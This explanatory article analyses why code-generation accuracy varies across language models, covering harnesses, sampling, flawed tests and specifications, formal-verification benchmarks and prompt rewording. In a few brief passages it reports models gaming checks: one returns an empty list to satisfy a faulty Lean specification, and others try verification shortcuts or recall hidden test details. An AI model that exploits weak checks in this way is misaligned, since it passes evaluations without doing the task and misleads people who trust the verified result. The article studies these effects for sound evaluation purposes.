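# Why the same prompt gives different code accuracy in different language models

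## What an identical prompt holds constant and what it leaves free

Large language models differ widely in how often they write correct code, even when given the same prompt (a description of the task in ordinary words). In *Accuracy, Stability, and Repeated-Run Reliability of Large Language Models*, Zhou, Choi and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the 100 newest free problems on LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and ran each problem five times. Under one fixed prompt, the share of attempts that passed all the tests ranged from 30.6% for Qwen-Max to 86.2% for o4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro. When they used shorter instructions instead, the pass rates of 13 of the 16 models changed by less than 3 percentage points.

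The gap between Qwen-Max and o4-mini is a model effect, meaning that correctness changes when the model changes while the prompt and task stay the same. A prompt effect is a change in correctness caused by different wording or formatting of the request, for the same model and task. The two prompts here had the same structure and differed mainly in how much instruction they contained, so the experiment could not show much about larger changes in wording. The model and prompt can also interact, so that part of the result depends on the particular pairing. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did better with the longer instructions (69.2% against 63.6%), while Gemini 3 Flash did worse (80.8% against 83.2%). Differences of that size may be due to chance, and distinguishing chance from a real effect requires statistical analysis.

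### From prompt to program

A model works on tokens, which are short chunks of text such as a word, part of a word, a bracket or a run of spaces. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, and the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software around the model then draws one token according to those probabilities, which is called sampling, and adds it to the text. The model and software repeat these steps for each new token until the program is complete.

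A setting called temperature controls how likely the software is to pick a less probable token. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 80% and the only alternative 20%. At temperature 1 the software uses those probabilities unchanged. At 0.5 they become about 94% and 6%, at 2 they become about 67% and 33%, and at 0 the software always picks the more probable token. A single different token near the start can result in a program that uses a different algorithm.

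The probabilities come from training, which has two broad stages. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it predicts the next token well across an enormous body of text and code. In post-training, they adjust the weights further, using example answers, ratings of the model's own answers, or rewards for code that passes tests. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) shows how much later training can matter. A 12-billion-parameter GPT model trained on general text solved none of 164 short Python problems at the first attempt. After further training on 159 gigabytes of Python files, it solved 28.8% of the same problems, and after more training on correct standalone functions, it solved 37.7%.

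### What can differ when the words do not

When two people paste the same sentence into two products, the user's words are the same, but the models may still receive different input. The tokenizers may differ. Chen and colleagues found that the tokenizer they had inherited from GPT-3 handled code badly, mostly because of the spaces that indent it. Adding special tokens for runs of spaces let them represent the same code with about 30% fewer tokens. Each family of models also learns its own chat template in post-training. The template is a set of hidden markers that show where the user's message starts and where the answer should begin. Whoever runs the product often adds a system prompt, a block of standing instructions, before the user's words.

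Many current models also write out long reasoning before they answer, and the reasoning budget caps its length. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 53.8% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's attempts passed without this reasoning and 71.6% passed with it. The runs with reasoning also had a higher limit on total output (24,576 tokens rather than 4,096), so reasoning may not account for the whole gain.

Then comes the harness, the software around a model that supplies tools, feedback and repeated attempts. A bare model answers once. Inside a harness it can open files, run its code, read the error message and try again. Even one simple tool can change a lot: Kjellberg, Staron and Fotrousi (2026), in *From LLMs to Agents in Programming*, let 16 models revise their C programs for up to five rounds using a compiler's error messages, and the share of programs that compiled rose by between 5.3 and 79.4 points, depending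 on the model. (A program can compile and still do the wrong thing, so this is not a gain in correctness.)

Researchers disagree about how much the choice of full harness matters. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) added a control that most earlier comparisons lacked by rerunning the same harness with nothing changed. They tested seven models in three widely used harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bug reports from open-source projects. On the 45 hardest tasks, swapping the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and so did a plain rerun. Some pairings of model and harness were real exceptions. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with one model and beat one of them by 14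 with another. Some of the large published gaps may also come from a poor fit between harness and benchmark, since Liu and Han cite one harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a full one.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports that, across many benchmarks, the range of model effects is 5.2 times the range of harness effects. The model usually matters more than the harness, but a published score depends on the whole setup. In Dan, Da and colleagues' *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), for example, Claude Opus 5 resolves 99.4% of tasks and Gemini 3.8 Flash resolves 94.9%, but the two entries also use different harnesses and reasoning settings.

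Even with all of that fixed, random sampling can change the result from run to run. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed on 53.8% of attempts but solved only 36% of Zhou and colleagues' problems on all five runs. Qwen-Turbo passed on just 34.4% of attempts but solved 32% of the problems every time, so it succeeded on nearly the same problems in each run.

### Tests and verifiers

All these percentages depend on how evaluators judge correctness. They usually run the code on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. HumanEval, now a standard benchmark, consists of 164 problems that Chen and colleagues wrote, with 7.7 such tests each on average. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) raised that average to about 764, and the stricter tests could reverse the ranking of two models.

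Tests can be too strict or too lax, and lax tests let wrong code pass. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 4,487 solutions that had passed the official tests of five benchmarks. AI agents wrote new tests from each task's stated requirements, and the study kept only tests that the reference solution passed. Of the solutions, 34.4% failed at least one valid new test. Another AI agent decided which new tests were fair, so the exact figure depends on its judgement, but anyone can rerun the tests. In one case, the official tests checked only that one compressed file was shorter than another, so they passed a model's code that cut off the end of the file and made it unreadable.

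When tests are too strict, correct code fails. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Engineers found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. One set of tests imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that wasn't in the task description, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-Bench Pro, which Dan and colleagues went on to repair, and estimates that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

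The other way to judge code is by proof. Someone writes a specification of what the program must do in a formal language, and a verifier such as Dafny, Verus or Lean checks a proof that the code meets it. In Dafny, a specification has preconditions, which define the allowed inputs, and postconditions, which define what must be true of the result. A proof is a much stronger guarantee than a test because it covers every input the preconditions allow instead of just one, provided the specification correctly describes what the program should do.

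A formal specification often allows more than one output for the same input. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) describes a task that asks how many rungs to add to a ladder so that no step exceeds a given distance, but the postcondition requires only that the answer be zero or more. A program that always returns 0 therefore verifies, even for a ladder whose single rung is 463 units up with a maximum step of 1, where the original program returns 462. Of the 3,910 verified Dafny methods examined, 3,323 (85%) had specifications that allow more than one output for some input. Not all of those are mistakes, since a request to find any position of an item in a list can have several right answers. The ladder specification is plainly a mistake, as is one in *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) that fixes the length of a list of results but not its contents.

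A postcondition can also be missing altogether. Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, ran Claude Opus 4.7 on HumanEval in an existing setup that writes Dafny code first and converts it to Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the samples, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition. For those samples, Dafny checked properties such as termination but proved nothing general about the program's answers. The setup was working as designed, since its example prompt had no postcondition either. Vempaty and colleagues instead fault the acceptance rate as a poor summary of what such a setup proves.

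*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that a verifier can also reject a correct program with a correct specification if the program lacks a hint such as a loop invariant, a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop. A model's score on verified code therefore depends on both its programming skill and its ability to supply the hints a verifier needs to complete a proof.

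### Counting successes with pass@k

Because sampling is random, researchers often report pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers to a task is correct. One could draw k answers and look, but the result would be noisy. Chen and colleagues instead drew a larger number n, counted the c correct ones, and computed

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k answers that contain no correct one. Suppose a model gives 10 answers to a task and 3 are correct. There are C(10, 5) = 252 ways to pick five answers, and C(7, 5) = 21 of them use only the seven wrong ones. So pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 92%, while pass@1 is just 3 in 10. A benchmark's pass@k is the average over its tasks.

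The choice of k changes what a comparison measures. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that with a very large k, the score shows only whether a model has any chance of solving a task. The best temperature also depends on k. For one of Chen and colleagues' models, it was 0.2 for pass@1 and 0.8 for pass@100, because varied answers help when only one has to be right. Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who will ask once and use the answer.

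### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark is a sample of possible tasks, and a different sample would give a different score. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error, which measures how much the score typically varies between samples. For a score p on n independent problems with one answer each, it is √(p(1−p)/n). A model that scores 70% on HumanEval's 164 problems has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 164), or about 3.6 points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, from roughly 63% to 77%. If two models each score near 70% and only their totals are compared, the standard error of the difference is √2 times larger, so the gap must reach about 10 points to be statistically significant at the conventional 5% level.

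Comparing two models problem by problem is more precise than comparing their totals. Say model A solves 115 of the 164 problems and model B solves 123, a gap of 4.9 points. Calculated from the totals alone, the standard error of that gap is also 4.9 points, so the gap could easily be luck. But suppose both models solved the same 113 problems, A alone solved 2 and B alone solved 10. Only the 12 problems on which they differ help show which model is better. The standard error falls to 2.1 points, and the same gap is now statistically significant. The variance of the difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), so it shrinks when the two models find the same problems easy and the same ones hard.

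In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculated how large a gap in HumanEval scores is needed to tell apart two models that score around 50%. The gap must be 11 points if only total scores are compared, 8 if the models are compared problem by problem, and between 2 and 4 if many answers to each problem are also averaged. Averaging helps because it removes the randomness in sampling answers, though not the randomness in which problems were chosen for the benchmark.

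Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 as a substitute for averaging repeated answers to each question. In one of his examples, a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, the total variance of a single answer is 1/4 at both temperature 0 and temperature 1. Averaging can remove two thirds of that variance at temperature 1 but none at temperature 0, where all of it comes from the choice of questions.

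The more models a table compares, the more differences will appear by chance. Sixteen models make 120 pairs, and if all sixteen were equally good, a 5% test would still declare about six of those pairs different. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) addresses this problem. The 56-point spread among Zhou and colleagues' models is far too large to be due to chance on 100 problems, but many gaps between neighbours in a large table could be. At the top of Dan and colleagues' list, for instance, Claude Opus 5 has 99.4% and Claude Fable 5.1 has 99.1%, and their intervals overlap almost entirely.

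### A testable meaning for "intrinsic"

A model starts with random weights and can't write working code, so all of its ability comes from training. Chen and colleagues even found that starting from a model already trained on general text made training faster but didn't improve the final result. When a gap is too large to be luck, we therefore can't answer whether it reflects the model's intrinsic capability or a bias in its training.

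An experiment can settle a narrower question, which is how much of the gap remains once the models have had equal preparation for the task. Training exposure is how much a model has trained on material resembling the test, which can include the answers themselves. When OpenAI probed models from three companies on SWE-bench Verified, all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. In its written reasoning for one of them, it recalled a parameter that the hidden tests required but the task didn't specify.

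Model potential is how well a model performs after every model in the comparison has had the same task-specific training. If two models score 40% and 70% before this training and 80% and 81% after it, nearly all of the original gap came from a difference in exposure to the task. If they score 55% and 85% after it, that kind of practice does not explain the gap, which must come from the models' size, design or earlier training. Even then, the result applies only to that particular training, since a different or larger set of examples might suit the weaker model better.

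## Nine models and the same formal specifications in three proof languages

In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published *A benchmark for vericoding*, a collection of 12,504 formal specifications in Dafny, Verus and Lean. In vericoding, a model receives a formal specification and must write a program and a proof that the program meets it. The study gave nine models the same prompts and, as far as translation allowed, the same tasks in all three languages. Newer models have replaced all nine, so the scores are out of date, but the design shows how much a ranking can depend on the language and the set-up.

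### The task and the prompts

One of the shorter tasks asks for a program that adds two binary numbers, each stored as a list of digits with the lowest digit first. The file defines a valid list as one in which every item is 0 or 1. It also defines a function, `str2int`, that gives a list's value as the first digit plus twice the value of the rest, so [1, 1] is worth 3 and [0, 1] is worth 2. The precondition is that both inputs, v1 and v2, are valid. The postconditions are that the result is valid too and that

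str2int(result) = str2int(v1) + str2int(v2)

For the inputs [1, 1] and [0, 1], the list [1, 0, 1] is a correct answer because it represents 5. The list [1, 0, 1, 0] is also correct because the specification doesn't forbid extra zeros at the end.

The model receives this file with holes where the program and proof should go, and it returns one block of text per hole. A script inserts the blocks and rejects any that use a known trick for switching off the checks, such as Lean's `sorry`, which marks a proof as unfinished. The script then runs the verifier. If the verifier reports errors, a second prompt template gives the model the original file, its failed version and the error messages. Each model had five attempts per task, or ten on a set of arithmetic tasks called BigNum. Unlike in pass@5, where the five answers are independent, each retry builds on the previous attempt.

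Within each language, every model got the same prompt wording, so differences in their results come from the models. The templates for Dafny and Verus include sample syntax, but the one for Lean doesn't. The Lean template also lets the model use `sorry` in early attempts to get feedback on the rest of the proof. Bursuc and colleagues tried other wordings informally but did not fully optimise any of the templates. They suggest that examples of newer proof techniques might have helped in Lean, and examples of common library theorems in Verus.

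### Scores by model and language

| Model | Dafny (2,161 tasks) | Verus (2,166 tasks) | Lean (2,361 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | **67.5%** | 24.6% | 10.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 66.9% | 16.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5 | 66.1% | **30.9%** | **17.9%** |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.6% | 19.9% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.0% | 24.1% | 10.9% |
| Grok Code | 53.0% | 15.5% | 4.2% |
| GLM-4.5 | 42.0% | 16.6% | 1.6% |
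| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.2% | 9.8% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 36.2% | 6.1% | 0.0% |
| Model union | 82.2% | 44.3% | 26.8% |

GPT-5-mini came second in Dafny, slightly ahead of GPT-5, but in Lean GPT-5 solved three times as many tasks as GPT-5-mini. The small gap in Dafny could easily be chance. With about 2,000 independent tasks, two models that both score near 66% must differ by almost 3 points to be distinguishable from their totals alone. Many of these tasks are near-duplicates, so the true threshold is higher. The 12-point gap in Lean is far too large to be chance, and testing the two models only in Dafny would not have revealed it.

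The ranking also depends on where the tasks came from. In Verus, GPT-5 led overall, but Claude Opus 4.1 beat it by 63.4% to 49.4% on VerifiedCogen, a set of Rust programs. In Lean, Claude Sonnet 4 beat GPT-5 by 24.0% to 18.4% on problems from APPS, a collection of Python exercises. A different mix of sources could have changed the overall winner in some languages.

A separate test used DafnyBench, a set of 782 existing Dafny programs with the proof hints removed. The models had to restore enough hints for Dafny to accept each program. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on 89.2% of the 782, while GPT-5 succeeded on 72.0% of the 768 it attempted, the lowest score of the seven models reported. Bursuc and colleagues attribute GPT-5's result to a limit of about 8,200 tokens on each answer. If GPT-5 hit the limit and three retries didn't help, the attempt counted as a failure. So at least part of this apparent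 difference between models came from a test set-up that suited GPT-5 poorly.

The study also tested whether adding a plain-language description to the formal specification improved results on 157 tasks from Verina, a benchmark of programming problems with Lean specifications. The models solved the tasks in Dafny and Verus. In Dafny, six models did slightly worse with the description and three did slightly better. GPT-5 fell from 76.4% to 68.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rose from 45.9% to 49.0%. Neither language showed a statistically significant improvement, though a test of this size could miss a real change of a few points. When a formal specification is too weak, a description might also lead the model to write what the user actually wanted, but the score wouldn't reflect this because the verifier would accept the wrong program too.

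### The best model and the model union

The model union, the share of tasks that at least one model solved, was 14.7 points above the best single model in Dafny, 13.4 in Verus and 8.9 in Lean. The results by source show that the models have different strengths to some extent, but the union also had nine times as many attempts as any single model, which could account for some of the gap. There was no control that ran the best model nine times from scratch to measure the effect of the extra attempts.

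Repeated runs of a single model can solve many more tasks than one run. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AlgoVeri*, tested models on 77 textbook algorithms and ran GPT-OSS-120B, a fairly weak open-weight model, ten times on the Dafny versions. An average run solved 13.5% of the tasks, and the ten runs together solved 28.6%. The 2025 union scores are therefore best read as what nine models could achieve together over many attempts, with a verifier to pick out the successes.

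### Why the scores were lower in Lean

Bursuc and colleagues think Lean's low scores probably come mostly from training, because models have been trained much more on Lean mathematics than on Lean code verification. Some of their data supports this. Two of the task sets come from the documentation of NumPy, a Python library for numerical arrays. One states its specifications in a simple format, and the other relies on mvcgen, a Lean feature that was new at the time. In Lean, the model union was 52.5% on the simple set but only 7.6% on the mvcgen set. In Dafny, which lacks the feature, the unions were 75.9% and 77.9%, so the underlying problems were probably about equally hard. Unfamiliarity with mvcgen is a natural explanation for the gap in Lean, although the new format may also make proofs inherently harder.

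The amount of training data can't fully explain these results, because all nine models did best in Dafny, which is rare too. *AxDafny* (Breen, Letson and colleagues, 2026) reports a GitHub search that found about 120,000 Dafny files, against 400 million in Python.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* gives a different explanation, which is that Dafny automates more of the proof. Dafny and Verus both use an SMT solver, a program that automatically works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic statements can all be true at once. To verify a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to n in Dafny, the model has to state the invariant that the total after i passes is i(i+1)/2, and the solver does the algebra. In Lean, the model usually has to write out the proof step by step, naming a theorem or proof procedure that works for each step. The drawback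 of Dafny's automation is that a bug in the large, complicated solver could let a false proof through, whereas Lean uses a small core program to check every step.

Verus also uses a solver, but it adds specifications to Rust, so the model must handle the limits of machine data types. In the Verus version of the binary addition task, each digit is an 8-bit integer, and the model must prove that the arithmetic never overflows. Dafny's integers have no size limit, so the Dafny version does not need this proof.

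The Lean version of this task is easier in one respect, because a Lean program can run `str2int` as ordinary code. It can therefore convert both lists to numbers, add them and convert the total back. The Dafny and Verus versions block this shortcut by allowing `str2int` only in specifications and proofs. Leo Yao (2026) reran part of the Lean benchmark in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, and Claude Opus 4.7 tried the shortcut on a closely related task.

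Zhao and colleagues reduced such differences by having experts write matching specifications in all three languages. Gemini 3 Flash still solved 40.3% of the tasks in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean, so bad translation can't explain the whole gap. The order of Verus and Lean is less certain, because GPT-5.3 Codex scored 11.7% in both, and over ten runs GPT-OSS-120B solved 11 of the 77 tasks in Lean and 8 in Verus.

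The kinds of errors also differed between languages. In Dafny, Gemini 3 Flash fixed most of its syntax errors within a few rounds and spent the remaining rounds on the logic of the proof. In Verus, it was still making syntax and type errors after 15 rounds. In Lean, it often cited theorems that didn't exist. A model with little training in a language would make mistakes like these, but strict syntax and a huge library of theorems could cause them even in a model with plenty of training.

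### Flawed specifications

Bursuc and colleagues checked the quality of the verified programs by reading five randomly chosen successes for each language and source. About 9% of the specifications were too weak, and another 15% were poor translations. One Lean specification was meant to require a sorted list without duplicates, but a logical error lets an empty list satisfy it for any input. A model exploited this error by writing a program that always returns an empty list.

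Weak specifications inflate scores, while contradictory or impossible ones lower them. The inspection covered only successful answers, so it couldn't measure how many specifications were contradictory or impossible. An automatic quality check flagged 49 blank definitions in the 62 Lean BigNum tasks. In *WybeCoder* (2026), models were allowed to prove that a specification was impossible to meet, and they did so for 12 tasks in its version of Verina.

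The Lean tasks based on HumanEval had the most serious faults. They came from CLEVER, a separate benchmark with its own specifications, and were not translations of the Dafny ones. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) used AI agents to audit CLEVER and found arguable errors in 80 of its 161 reference specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed and accepted all of these findings. A common mistake was to write "P and Q" where the specification needed "if P, then Q". Two tasks depended on unproved conjectures.

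These errors still explain little of the gap between Lean and Dafny. Counting a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it, the success rate on HumanEval was 93.2% in Dafny but only 8.1%, or 13 tasks, in Lean. Even if all 13 were among the 78 tasks that Sosso and colleagues considered sound, the success rate on those would be just 17%. Newer agents do far better on the same 78 tasks. GPT-5.4 produced verified programs for 72 in OpenAI's Codex harness, and Claude Opus 4.6 did so for 70 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

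### Newer models and fuller harnesses

In May 2026, Yao tested how much of that progress comes from the models and how much from the harness, using 423 of the Lean tasks from BigNum, VerifiedCogen and Verina. In the original harness, with five attempts and reasoning switched off, GPT-5.4 solved 24.6%, only slightly more than the 22.5% GPT-5 solved on the same tasks in 2025.

Yao then switched on reasoning, kept each task's whole conversation instead of starting over at each attempt, and added a tool for searching mathlib, Lean's main library of theorems. GPT-5.4 now solved 60.3% of the tasks within ten calls to the model and 95.0% within 50. On BigNum, the hardest set, it solved 19.4% within ten calls and 87.1% within 50.

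GPT-5.4's weights were the same throughout, so it did not need more training on Lean code verification to solve these tasks. The first jump did not come from more chances to run the verifier either. In ten calls, the model typically made about 17 library searches and submitted only three or four programs, fewer than the original five. Being able to look up theorems meant it didn't have to remember them, so lack of access to the library may explain some of what looked like a lack of training. However, Yao changed three things at once, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

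It also can't show that GPT-5 would have done as well in 2025 with the same tools. GPT-5.4 may have had more practice with Lean, and Yao notes that the benchmark's tasks could have been in its post-training data. The training explanation may therefore be partly right about the original nine models, but it doesn't explain GPT-5.4's 24.6% well.

The new harness changed the ranking too. GPT-5.4-mini had solved none of the 423 tasks in the original harness, but in the new one it solved 36.6% within ten calls and moved into second place, ahead of Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 29.6%. The original harness had put Sonnet at a disadvantage because more than half of Sonnet's responses contained several versions of its answer, and the harness read only the first, even if a later one corrected it. Combining models also lost most of its advantage over using GPT-5.4 alone. Six models together solved 31.7% of the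 tasks against GPT-5.4's 24.6% in the original harness, and 62.2% against 60.3% in the new one.

The same pattern appears in Dafny. Breen and colleagues built AxDafny, a harness in which a model proposes a complete program and a script checks that the specification is intact. Dafny then returns any errors, and a second model call checks for cheating that the script may have missed. The harness also keeps notes on lessons from earlier attempts. With up to 20 attempts, Gemini 3.1 Pro verified 725 of DafnyBench's 782 programs, or 92.7%.

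| Model | Tasks | Simple set-up | Fuller harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | DafnyBench | 68.5% (one attempt) | 92.7% (up to 20 attempts) |
| GPT-5.5, medium reasoning | DafnyBench | 54.6% (one attempt) | 88.9% (up to 20 attempts) |
| GPT-5.4 | 423 Lean tasks | 24.6% (five attempts, no reasoning) | 95.0% (50 calls, reasoning and search) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 423 Lean tasks | 0.0% (five attempts, no reasoning) | 57.0% (50 calls, reasoning and search) |
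| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 423 Lean tasks | 0.0% (five attempts, no reasoning) | 24.6% (50 calls, reasoning and search) |

On DafnyBench, the harness added 24 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 34 for GPT-5.5, and cut the gap between them from 13.9 points to 3.8. But the models had up to 20 attempts with the harness and only one without it, and 20 fresh attempts without feedback would also have solved more problems than a single attempt.

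Zhao and colleagues compared revision with fresh attempts for GPT-OSS-120B. With the same total number of answers, revising after verifier feedback worked no better than starting again, and long chains of revisions often did worse. Gemini 3 Flash kept improving as it revised, and its success rate in Dafny nearly tripled over 15 rounds, but the study did not compare its revisions with fresh attempts. The value of feedback seems to depend on whether the model can use it.

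The 92.7% is also a smaller advance than Breen and colleagues' comparison suggests. They compare it with 86.2% for *DafnyPro* (2026), a system that gives the model a hand-made library of proof hints. But Claude Opus 4.1 had already reached 89.2% in 2025 with a simple loop of ten attempts, and that year's models combined reached 96.8%. The rules against cheating differed between these tests, so differences of a few points mean little.

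DafnyBench supplies the program, so the model only has to add the proof hints. On a harder set of 250 competition problems, where the model must also write the program, AxDafny verified 56.4%, against 11.6% for a single attempt by GPT-5.5. AxDafny verified programs for 75 of the easy problems, but only 32 of them passed the original competition tests after conversion to Python. The other 43 ran out of time or memory, partly because the specifications didn't limit either and partly because the converted code runs slowly.

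These harness effects are much larger than those Liu and Han found on ordinary bug reports, but their study compared complete harnesses with each other, while most comparisons here are between a complete harness and almost none. Still, the choice between complete harnesses can sometimes matter a lot. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports results for GPT-5.6 Sol on 100 Lean software-verification tasks, with the same proof tools connected to two coding agents. The model solved all 100 tasks through Codex, but only 67 through OpenCode, or 70 when OpenCode had an extra set of Lean tools.

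## Rewording the prompt for ten models

Most of the comparisons so far gave the models a single wording of each task. If that wording suits some models better than others, part of the gap between them comes from the interaction between model and wording. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) measured how much wording matters by damaging task descriptions in three ways and giving ten models both the original and the damaged versions. Newer models have since replaced all ten, so the scores don't describe current models.

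### Three ways to damage a description

The descriptions came from two benchmarks, HumanEval and LiveCodeBench. HumanEval's descriptions are short, averaging 231 characters. The study used 1,055 programming contest problems from LiveCodeBench, each with a full description, limits on the input values, defined input and output formats, and several worked examples.

One HumanEval problem asks for a function called `intersperse` that inserts a number between every two consecutive elements of a list. It includes one example, in which the list [1, 2, 3] and the number 4 give [1, 4, 2, 4, 3]. GPT-5-mini wrote up to three damaged versions of each description:

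- **Missing requirement:** The new instruction is just to insert the number into the list, with nothing about where.
- **Vaguer wording:** The function becomes `place_between`, and it puts a "filler" between "neighboring entries".
- **Typing errors:** The text and code contain misspellings and broken punctuation, such as a missing colon.

Vaguer wording and typing errors mostly leave the task unchanged, so the resulting changes in accuracy show the effect of the prompt. Deleting a requirement changes the task, but the tests still check for it. A function that puts the 4 at the end of the list would follow the new instruction but fail the tests, and only the example shows that this position is wrong.

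Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0. The table gives the percentage of problems solved with the original description and the change in percentage points after each kind of damage.

| Model | HumanEval, original | Missing requirement | Vaguer wording | Typing errors | LiveCodeBench, original | Missing requirement | Vaguer wording | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
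| CodeLlama-7B | 37.2 | −7.9 | −7.9 | 0.0 | 8.1 | +0.3 | +0.1 | −0.3 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6 | −15.3 | −12.2 | −3.7 | 16.3 | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 82.3 | −14.6 | −6.7 | −0.6 | 20.5 | −0.2 | +1.7 | 0.0 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9 | −14.7 | −11.6 | −3.1 | 6.8 | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Codestral-22B | 72.6 | −14.1 | −7.4 | −1.9 | 23.0 | −0.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| CodeLlama-34B | 51.2 | −9.1 | −6.1 | −1.2 | 13.6 | −2.0 | −0.5 | −1.2 |
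| DeepSeek-Coder-33B | 72.0 | −10.4 | −3.7 | +1.8 | 20.3 | −0.9 | −0.4 | −1.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4 | −12.2 | −1.3 | +1.2 | 32.0 | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3 | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 | 52.5 | −4.0 | 0.0 | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7 | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0.0 | 51.1 | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Average | 73.1 | −11.8 | −7.1 | −1.1 | 24.4 | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

### Why LiveCodeBench scores barely moved

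Leaving out a requirement lowered every model's score by at least 7.9 points on HumanEval, but by under 1 point on average on LiveCodeBench. Akli and colleagues attribute the difference to LiveCodeBench problems containing the same information more than once. In one problem, the task is to find the smallest possible sum of n distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to k. The altered version omits the words "distinct positive". Taken literally, the problem then has no answer, because negative numbers could make the sum as low as you like. But the worked examples remain, and for n = 5 and k = 4 the answer is 18, which is 1 + 2 + 4 + 5 + 6. Negative or repeated numbers would allow a smaller sum (five ones add up to only 5), so a model can work out from the example that the numbers must be positive and can't repeat.

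The two benchmarks also differ in difficulty, and a model that solves 8% of LiveCodeBench can't lose 10 points there. *Defective Task Descriptions in LLM-Based Code Generation* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026), a companion study, helps separate the two explanations. It adds MBPP, a set of 974 short, simple problems on which GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 score about 50%, much as they do on LiveCodeBench. With a requirement missing, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8.9 points on MBPP and 1.5 on LiveCodeBench, which fits the repetition explanation. But GPT-5-mini lost nearly the same on both, 5.1 and 4.0 points. Removing the worked examples from LiveCodeBench and damaging the descriptions again would be a more direct test, but neither study did this.

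### Answers that improved

Leaving out a requirement changed average accuracy on LiveCodeBench only slightly, but it changed many individual answers. Across the ten models, 387 correct answers became wrong and 294 wrong answers became correct. On HumanEval, the omission broke 240 answers and fixed 47. Two models, GPT-5-mini (105 answers broken, 65 fixed) and CodeLlama-34B (30 broken, 10 fixed), lost more on LiveCodeBench than chance can easily explain.

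In the study, some rewordings fixed a model's wrong code. One LiveCodeBench problem gives a network of roads between cities and asks for the shortest trip that visits every city. In the sample network, the roads total 9 in length, and the longest route between two cities is 7. Driving every road twice takes 18 and ends back at the start. Leaving out the return along the longest route saves 7, so the answer is 11. Claude Sonnet 4 instead subtracted the length of the longest single road, which is 4, and got 14. After the line limiting road lengths to 10⁹ was removed from the description, the model used the right formula.

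Akli and colleagues think the limit acted as a cue for a memorised method that didn't fit the problem. They sorted 54 of Claude Sonnet 4's fixes by likely cause and attributed 35% to cues of this kind and another 39% to constraints that had led the model to read the input in the wrong format.

Cues may well explain some of the fixes, but many of the changes between right and wrong answers look like ordinary instability. Typing errors don't remove misleading limits, yet the study's totals imply that they fixed about 296 LiveCodeBench answers and broke about 338, nearly as many changes as a missing requirement caused. Any change to the input can make a borderline answer right or wrong, even at temperature 0.

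Akli and colleagues mainly reply to this worry that some problems improved for several models. With vaguer wording, 69 problems went from wrong to right for at least two models, and with a missing requirement, 27 did. But if each model's improvements had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, we would expect about 58 and 31. The overlap is therefore weak evidence that the original descriptions were misleading. Sampling several answers to each original prompt would show how often wrong answers become right without any rewording.

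### When rewording changes the ranking

In these experiments, damaging the prompt mostly reordered models whose scores were already close. DeepSeek-Coder's 6.7B and 33B versions were one problem apart on the original HumanEval, but the larger one led by 7.9 points when the wording was vaguer. Leaving out a requirement dropped GPT-5-mini from first to second on LiveCodeBench, behind Claude Sonnet 4, but raised it from fourth to first on MBPP. Most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

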